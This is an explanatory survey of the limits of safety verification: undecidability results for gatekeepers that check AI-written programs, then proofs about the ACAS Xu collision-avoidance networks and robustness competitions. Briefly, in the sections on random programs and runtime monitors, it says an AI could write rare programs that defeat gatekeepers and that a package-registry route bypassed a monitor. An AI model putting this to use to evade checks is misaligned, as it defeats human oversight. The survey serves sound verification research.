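Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. It covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, rather than on its text, and that some programs have and others lack. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it correctly identifies prime numbers. Given a program Q that identifies primes and any other program M, one can build a program that first runs M and, if M stops, runs Q. This combined program identifies primes exactly when M stops, so a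 checker that could always decide whether a program identifies primes would also solve the halting problem.

The same construction works for safety. Suppose M searches for a solution to a puzzle and stops only if it finds one, and a larger program runs M and then takes a forbidden action, such as deleting a database. The larger program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Kang and Kim point out that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it concerns the results a program computes, while a forbidden action can happen along the way. Turing's original theorem was closer to the safety question. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol.

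*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program, only a few lines long, that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved in November 2026. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10^18, so no realistic test would catch the program even if it were unsafe. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but a similar program could be written using another unsolved problem.

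### Superintelligence and arbitrary programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this construction to an AI far more capable than people. They argued that such an AI could run any program, so guaranteeing that it never does harm would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program, which is impossible. Many popular accounts took the paper to show that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences.

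*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that the theorems rule out a procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about one program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

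Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its operation. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program step by step, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle, because people choose what to do for reasons. CSER accepts that a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

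CSER is right that the impossibility result holds only for an AI with no restriction on what it runs. The engineering suggestion has become harder to follow since 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs. But someone can still check each program before it runs and refuse the ones that fail.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies an arrangement in which an AI submits programs and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper is given the rule and the program's code and has no time limit, but it must back every verdict with a certificate that a verifier can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether a sound verifier could confirm the verdict for every program that breaks the rule, and whether one could do so for every program that keeps it.

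| Rule | Can a verifier confirm every violation? | Can a verifier confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A certificate that a program breaks a prohibition only has to contain the number of steps after which it does so. The verifier runs the program for that many steps and checks whether the violation occurs. No comparable method works for every compliant program, because a verifier that could confirm compliance in every such case could also confirm that every puzzle without a solution has none, which no verifier can do.

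The rule about secrets is harder to check because confirming either compliance or a violation can require waiting forever. Pérez-Acle compares what a program publishes when a secret bit is 0 and when it is 1. Two different values in the same position prove a leak. But if one run has published a value and the other has published nothing, the second run may never publish anything, which is a leak, or it may just be slow. The rule about requests has a similar problem, since a program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next one, and a program that hasn't answered yet may still be working.

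A more general theorem underlies all three results. A verifier can confirm every program of a given kind only if a finite record of each program's visible behaviour proves that it is of that kind, whatever it does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who need checkable rules to require something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. Compliance is then easy to confirm, but a program that has published the statement can still delete the database, so a rule like this can't replace a prohibition.

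Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any sound verifier, a safe program that the verifier will never approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and act, so the verifier would have approved an unsafe program. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe program, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its verifier. An improved verifier may approve the old program, but the same construction produces a new safe program that the improved verifier will not approve.

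A more capable AI can't remove this limit either. Kang and Kim consider an AI that attacks each program a limited number of times and declares it safe if every attack fails. They prove that it will declare infinitely many unsafe programs safe, no matter how well it chooses its attacks or how it decides how many to make.

### Time limits

Real systems usually limit how long a program may run. With a limit of T steps, a gatekeeper can check whether a program is safe by running it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case, even if it analyzes the code instead of running it. His proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker returns "safe" with enough steps left, the program performs the forbidden action, and if the checker returns "unsafe", the program does nothing. The checker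 can avoid an error only by taking so long that the program has no time left to act.

Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers, with limits T between 8 and 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full limit was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One ran the program for half the limit, and another searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

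Listing every state of a machine with finite memory avoids the halting problem, but the list is usually far too long. Pérez-Acle's argument also rules out a reliable shortcut. If programs can use m bits of memory, a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. It also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. A checker can be faster if it sometimes returns "unknown".

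A gatekeeper can also let the program run and block the forbidden action just before it happens. Kang and Kim note that this replaces a claim about the program with a claim about the monitor. The guarantee then requires showing that every route to the forbidden action passes through the monitor. In OpenAI's test environment, the route through the package registry bypassed it.

### A list of acceptable programs

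It may be enough for a gatekeeper to approve every program that users need and none that break the rule, while being free to approve or reject the remaining safe programs. Pérez-Acle writes this as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where P is the set of all programs that keep the rule, O is the set the gatekeeper must approve, and A is the set it does approve. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some set A between O and P has a membership test that always finishes. If O contains every safe program, then A must equal P, and the problem is undecidable again.

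Pérez-Acle's simplest example is the list of all programs that load a number and return it. The list is infinite, but it is easy to tell from the code whether a program is on it, and every program on it follows all three rules. The Linux operating system uses a more practical version for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the system's core. The eBPF verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe programs too. Proof-carrying code works similarly, with A containing the programs that come with a valid proof.

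Such a list excludes some safe machines, and Pérez-Acle measured how many using toy machines small enough to classify completely. A list that admits only machines with no forbidden action accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For the rule about secrets, he used a list of machines that publish nothing, and the share of safe machines accepted fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. Exact answers are possible for machines this small, so these losses occur because the lists are crude. A finer list would admit more safe machines, but someone would have to prove it sound.

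The guarantee still holds if a different AI writes the programs, because the test result depends only on the program. It may not hold after a change to the programming language. If an update lets an old instruction delete a database, the list may contain unsafe programs, and someone has to prove it sound again.

### How often random programs cause trouble

Many of the programs in these proofs are unusual, and some run the checker on themselves. To find out how often the problem arises without such tricks, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it hadn't performed the forbidden action by then. The error counts leave out programs that he could not establish as safe or unsafe.

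Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe, and most of those acted within the first few steps. An 8-step test wrongly approved none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. For the longest programs, the error rate fell to 2.9 per cent with 16 steps and 0.2 per cent with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

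Longer tests did not remove all the errors for the rule about secrets. At limits from 64 steps to the maximum of 4,096, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs wrongly rejected at the longer limits and found that every one published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that varied with the secret. Wherever the test stops, one run is ahead of the other, so the program appears to leak the secret.

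He also ran all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions. Methods that return a verdict only with a certificate settled 98.2 per cent of them for the prohibition. For the rule about secrets, they settled 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status he knew. They made no errors in either case.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. His numbers support this for random programs, but random strings of instructions are a poor stand-in for the programs that AI agents write. A useful program may run for hours before it does anything irreversible. An AI trying to get past a gatekeeper could also deliberately write one of the rare programs that defeat it. The programs that defeated the seven gatekeepers were only a few hundred characters long.

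### A system that never errs and people who trust it

Some theorems concern what a reliable system must give up. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in the title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it answers every question correctly or abstains, for instance by answering "don't know".
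- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the first version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan called the first property "safe" and the last one artificial general intelligence. The terms in the 2026 revision fit the theorem better, because a system can be accurate in this sense and still help someone do harm.

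The proof uses a program that calls the AI system and asks whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers that it does, the program loops forever. If the system gives any other answer, the program stops at once. An accurate system can't answer that the program stops, because the program would then loop forever. It therefore gives some other answer, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can use this argument to prove that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer, so it lacks human-level reasoning by the definition above.

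This simple version assumes that the system always finishes and involves no randomness. Panigrahy and Sharan remove both assumptions with a program that inspects a written record of the system's steps instead of running the system. They also prove a version about whether a program ever enters a state on a list of harmful ones. In a version with a time limit of T steps, a person can show in a few lines that a program won't stop within the limit, while the system needs almost T steps to reach an answer.

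The result still holds when the system's answers don't have to be exact. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that either estimate a probability to within 0.25 or abstain. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of trust. The person's proof assumes that the system is accurate and establishes nothing if it isn't. If everyone stopped trusting an accurate system, the theorem would no longer apply to it, although the system's abilities and answers would stay the same.

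The definition of human-level reasoning is also stricter than the name suggests, as people can fail it too. If Alice asserts only true things, she can't assert the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence." The sentence is therefore true, and Bob can prove it if he trusts her. By the same definition, an accurate and trusted Alice would lack human-level reasoning. The theorem describes a gap between any reasoner and another who reasons about it, who could also be an AI. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that a new system could solve the problem constructed to defeat the old one, though it would face a problem of its own. They also say they don't want to argue that people reason better than AI in general.

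The theorem therefore places only a modest limit on usefulness. An accurate system must fail on certain self-referential problems, but Panigrahy and Sharan accept that it could still solve a vast number of others. The result gives no reason to expect failures in medicine or engineering, where few questions depend on how the system will answer them. However, Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call a general-purpose AI may make self-reference more common.

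### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to derive a limit on verification from the amount of information in an AI's behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record. Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI as a string x, containing the input, the output and the policy the output must satisfy, and writes K(x) for the complexity of x.

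By the theorem, any sound system of axioms has a threshold for n above which no statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n" has a proof. Suppose such statements did have proofs for very large n. A program could search all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the x in that proof's statement. This program needs a fixed number of bits for the search, plus roughly log₂ n bits to write down n. If the search takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, yet it prints a string that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

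Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out proofs that an interaction is that complex, whether or not it complies. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed command must not exceed 50 kilometres per hour, and the input is a camera image with millions of unpredictable bits. A verifier can certify every compliant interaction by checking the speed command, even if nobody can prove how complex the image is. The conclusion holds for some policies, such as a rule about whether a program stops, but the halting problem already shows that. Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance, which presupposes that compliant outputs have such proofs.

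### Designing around the theorems

The theorems show that no checker can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For programs with a time limit, they also show that no checker can be always right and always much faster than running the program. It is still possible to prove particular programs safe, but Kang and Kim note that, for any given consistent set of axioms, some safe programs have no proof of safety. Engineers who build first and look for a proof afterwards may end up with one of these programs. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing any system that contains an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before anyone deploys it.

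Pérez-Acle's main theorems apply only under three conditions. The programs must be able to express any computation without a time limit, the rule must concern their behaviour rather than their text, and every verdict must rest on checkable evidence. Designers can avoid the theorems' limits by restricting the programming language or by making a rule about the text. For example, it is easy to check that a program contains no instruction that deletes a database. If the language offers no other way to delete one, this check guarantees that the program never will. Both choices exclude some useful programs, and the number excluded can't be determined from the theorems.

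According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a system that rewrites itself can be checkable at any fixed moment, but no algorithm can carry the check across the system's changes. An ordinary neural network with fixed weights is much easier to check in this respect. It performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise for a single pass. Whether someone can verify such a network depends on its size, the range of inputs and the computing time available.

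## Proofs about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its neural networks have been a standard test for network verification since 2017. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out bad advice in untested situations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a computer can prove some properties of these networks for every input in a given range.

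### What the networks compute

ACAS Xu bases its advice on seven quantities:

- ρ is the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder, in feet.
- θ is the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading in radians.
- ψ is the intruder's heading, measured in the same way.
- v_own and v_int are the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second.
- τ is the time in seconds until the two aircraft are no longer separated in height.
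- The last quantity is the previous advisory.

The designers chose nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a separate network for each combination of τ and the five possible previous advisories. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

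Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. By the first, "clear of conflict" must never score badly if the intruder is far away and much slower:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500.

By the third, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

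if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest score.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

To prove such a property, a verifier searches for an input within the stated ranges whose output breaks the rule. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds. Without the ReLU units, the network would be a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, could do the search quickly.

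A ReLU unit is linear for positive inputs and for negative inputs, so each case can be handled separately. In the two-unit network described earlier, y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x between 0 and 2, the first unit needs no split because x is never negative. The second unit is split at x = 1. If x ≤ 1, then y = 2x, which is at most 2. If x ≥ 1, then y = x + 1, which is at most 3. The maximum is therefore 3, whereas the upper bound from the interval method was 4.

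Each additional unit can double the number of cases. For 300 units there may be 2^300, a number with 91 digits.

No method is likely to avoid this growth for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds violations quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for a way to make many clauses true at once, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network can compute

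1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

for each clause, where the q's are its three parts. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results, and with n clauses the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few more units keep every input close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve all these puzzles quickly. Unlike the halting problem, this is only a limit on speed, since checking every case would always give the answer eventually.

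Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as possible. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily fail to satisfy the ReLU function. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether the network's output can be 0.5 or more. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and sets the network's output to 0.5. To match this, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5, then that unit's input, and then x. The second unit's input is now −0.5, and its output is correctly 0. All the values are consistent, so Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting.

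In the experiments, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times. It also kept narrowing the range of each value, which can show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative. Once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, this narrowing often determined the sign of every other unit's input. Reluplex took at most 93 seconds on each of eight simple questions about two of the networks. Katz and colleagues also gave five general-purpose solvers up to four hours per question, and the best solved three of the eight.

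### Bounding first and splitting later

Today's best tools compute bounds first and split only if the bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way.

For each unit that could be on or off, the tool finds straight lines that lie above and below the unit's output. In the two-unit network, ReLU(x − 1) is never below the line α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. It follows that

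y ≤ 2x − α(x − 1).

With α = 0, the bound is 2x, which is at most 4, the same as the interval bound. With α = 1, it is x + 1, which is at most 3, the true maximum, so no split is needed. Unlike intervals, the lines reflect that both units depend on the same x. In a large network, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits one unit into its two cases and calculates new bounds for each. It drops every case in which the property now holds and splits the rest again. Specialists call this branch and bound, and graphics processors speed it up by working on many cases at once. For small networks, some tools, such as PyRAT (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024), split the input ranges instead.

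### Results on the ten properties

The hours in the table are Reluplex's total computing time for the networks it settled. At the 2026 competition, the tools had to check the first four properties on all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had left out.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and slow: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, 4 unfinished (110 hours) | Proved for all 45 |
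| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Violated by 35 of 36 (23 hours) | Violated by 39 of 45 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 tested (8 hours) | Proved for the same 42, violated by the other 3 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 tested (3 hours) | Proved for the same 42, violated by the other 3 |
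| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved for 1 network (5 hours) | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network (50 hours) | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Unfinished | Violated |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated (11 hours) | Violated |
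| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left turn | Proved for 1 network (28 hours) | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network (6 hours) | Proved |

Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property. In 2026, PyRAT proved it in 1 to 3 seconds per network, not counting start-up, though on much newer hardware. α,β-CROWN found a violation of the seventh property in 0.37 seconds. The violation shows that one network sometimes advises a strong turn even though the aircraft will stay separated in height for another 100 seconds. Three tools resolved all 186 combinations of property and network, proving 139 and finding violations in 47.

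Most of these violations are not faults in the networks. Katz and colleagues found that the second property was too strict, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and this is acceptable. They had also never required the three networks that violate the third and fourth properties to satisfy them. Those networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for at least another minute. The violation of the eighth property did reveal a fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

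The two sets of results also differ for one network. Katz and colleagues checked the second property on 36 networks and reported violations in 35, but in 2026 the tools found violations in only 34 and proved the property for the other two. Rounding errors could explain the difference, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues warned that their safeguards against them did not guarantee soundness.

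### What the proofs leave out

The proofs cover only the advice a network gives for the inputs it receives, which may be wrong if, for example, a sensor misreports the distance. They don't show that the aircraft will turn as advised, or that the intruder won't turn the same way. Safety also depends on other software choosing the right network, for example when τ is 30 seconds and the nearest networks are for 20 and 40.

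None of the ten properties rules out a collision. The third covers two aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second unless they are at different heights. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 7 metres to the side in that time. A useful warning has to come earlier, which this property doesn't require. The property also allows a turn in the wrong direction. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

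Such a proof has to combine the network with equations for how the aircraft move, like the proof about the car in the crosswind. Some tools in the competition can do this. CORA, for example, can analyse a network that keeps a car at a safe distance over a period of time.

The theorems about the networks remain true if engineers replace a sensor, because they concern only the numbers the networks receive. Retraining produces a different network and generally requires new proofs, but rerunning all the proofs now takes minutes for networks this small.

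### The size limit

ACAS Xu is now among the easier tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems. The competition grew to 11 teams and 24 sets in 2026. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 violations.

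Many of the problems concern local robustness, where the verifier tries to prove that the network's label stays the same under any allowed small change to one picture's pixels. The proof doesn't cover other pictures. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks.

| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
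|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators, some with transformer layers | 0.5 to 68 million | Generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 36 of 45, all violations |
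| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are large but have only five inputs, and the problems limit these to small ranges. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but they multiply values together and use other operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The transformer problems are also harder because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them for the competition, left out those that a simple bound could solve.

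Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but this result is doubtful. The α,β-CROWN team had also left out most of the problems with known violations, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would probably not be caught. On other problems, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The competition can check a violation by running the network on the reported input, but it has no such check for a proof, so the organisers accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, and α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check.

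This matters more as AI starts to write the verifiers. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 of the problems without a penalty, which is good evidence that it works but doesn't prove that it is sound.

Memory is another limit. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), the usual programs for calculating bounds need the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted methods for training large models to spread this data over several processors.

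This kind of proof is not yet possible for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that solvers and bounding methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work toward a weaker guarantee, a proven bound on the probability of rare unsafe outputs.

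The competition includes problems about language, but their networks are tiny. In one set, a language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their number lists. The tools then had to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding violations in the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model, so a new variant of the sentence could still fall outside the box.

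### What verifiability costs in accuracy

The ACAS Xu proofs took computing time but didn't reduce accuracy, because Katz and colleagues verified the networks without changing them. But an image classifier trained only for accuracy often has no robustness to prove, because tiny changes to a picture can change its label. Certified training addresses this by training the network for good worst-case bounds as well as accuracy.

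Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report both kinds of accuracy for six networks with certified training. Each test set has 10,000 images, and the verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images and TinyImageNet has 200. Colour values range from 0 to 255, and the second column gives the largest permitted change to each value.

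| Images | Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

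Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training lowers this accuracy by about 10 percentage points for changes of up to 2, and by almost 40 points for changes of up to 8. People can barely see changes of either size.

Making the network wider can also make it harder to verify. For changes of up to 2 on CIFAR-10, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower. The verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images for the wide network, so the lower figure doesn't show that it is less robust. If all the unfinished images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent.

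Newer training methods improve these figures but still involve a trade-off between certified and ordinary accuracy. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), achieves the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), generally keeps higher ordinary accuracy but certifies fewer images and needs more computing time for training or verification.

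## What happens to robustness proofs when an image classifier is altered

Developers often compress an image classifier before installing it in a phone, camera or car. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, for example as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Developers may also fine-tune the network, which means training it further. The altered network still gives most pictures the same label, but a robustness proof for the original doesn't automatically apply to it.

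### Local robustness and the number of queries

A classifier is locally robust at a picture x if it gives the same label to every picture in a chosen region around x. To prove this, a verifier must show that that label has the highest score for every picture in the region. The region may contain every version of x in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount, or every version in which someone has repainted a small patch, changed any three pixels or rotated the picture by up to 5 degrees.

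Some of these regions are too irregular to handle in one piece, so the verifier splits them into separate queries. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels. A 2-by-2 patch fits in 27 × 27 = 729 positions, which makes 729 queries per image. There are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels from an image. Unless it can reuse earlier work, the verifier has to answer every query again for each compressed version of the network.

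### Proof templates

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reuse part of the work through templates, which earlier researchers had used to share proofs between queries about a single network. A template is a region in the middle of the network that the verifier certifies once. The method works as follows:

1. The verifier looks for a large region around the original picture that it can prove safe.
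2. It calculates the range of every unit at a middle layer for that region. These ranges form a box, which is the template.
3. It checks that every point in the box leads to the correct label, which involves only the layers after the template.
4. For each new query, it calculates the ranges at the same middle layer. If they all lie inside the template, the query is proved. If not, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

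A small network adapted from the paper shows the steps. Its first layer computes a = 5x₁ + 5x₂ and b = 5x₁ − 5x₂ from two inputs. Suppose the correct label's lead over the other label is 3·ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), and the template allows a from 0.5 to 3.5 and b from −2 to 1. The smallest lead in this box is 3·0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the template is valid. For a query with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, a lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and b between −2 and −1. Both ranges are inside the template, so the proof is finished.

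The template stays valid however an engineer changes the earlier layers, because its validity depends only on the layers after it and on the specification. The verifier does have to run the queries through the earlier layers again, since the queries' ranges may have changed. If b becomes 5x₁ − 6x₂, for example, its range in the query becomes −2.4 to −1.3, which is partly outside the template. The verifier then has to complete this query without the template, and it succeeds, with a lead of at least 4.5.

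A change to the later layers can invalidate the template itself. If the factor 3 falls to 1.5, the smallest lead in the box is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the template can no longer be used to prove safety. The query is still safe, because its own lead is at least 2.25.

| What changes | Work on each template | Work on each query |
|---|---|---|
| Only layers up to the template | None | Recalculate its ranges and compare them with the template |
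| Only layers after the template | Certify it again | None, if its ranges were inside a template that is still valid |
| Layers on both sides | Certify it again | Recalculate its ranges and compare them with the template |

Quantisation and pruning usually alter layers on both sides of the middle layer, so Ugare and colleagues adapt each template before they check it. Their tool, FANC, runs the original image through the compressed network, finds the point it reaches at the middle layer, and widens the template to include that point and a small margin around it. FANC then discards every template that fails the check. It proves at least as many queries as the ordinary verifier because it falls back on that verifier whenever the templates don't help.

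The researchers tested four networks with between 1,400 and 8,960 units, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. All four were trained for robustness, because the verifier fails on most queries about networks that were not. FANC checked quantised networks up to 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary verifier, with a median of 1.55 times. For pruned networks, the maximum was 2.8 times and the median 1.48 times.

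These figures leave out the time needed to make the templates. Including that time, the overall speed-up for verifying the original network and one quantised version was between 0.99 and 2.35. The benefit can also disappear suddenly as more weights are pruned. For one MNIST network, FANC was 2.8 times as fast as starting afresh with 60 per cent of the weights pruned, 1.09 times as fast at 70 per cent, and slightly slower at 80 per cent.

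Between 28 and 85 per cent of the adapted templates passed the check, depending on the network and the number format. Compression is not the only reason for the failures. In one MNIST network with 16-bit decimals, a quarter of the templates failed even though the layers' outputs differed from the original's by at most two ten-millionths. A more likely cause there is the widening, or storing the templates as simple boxes.

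### Reusing the case splits

Templates save no time when every pixel may change a little at once, because each picture then produces only one query. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* presents a tool, IVAN, that can help here by reusing the old proof's case splits, which treat positive and negative inputs to a ReLU unit separately.

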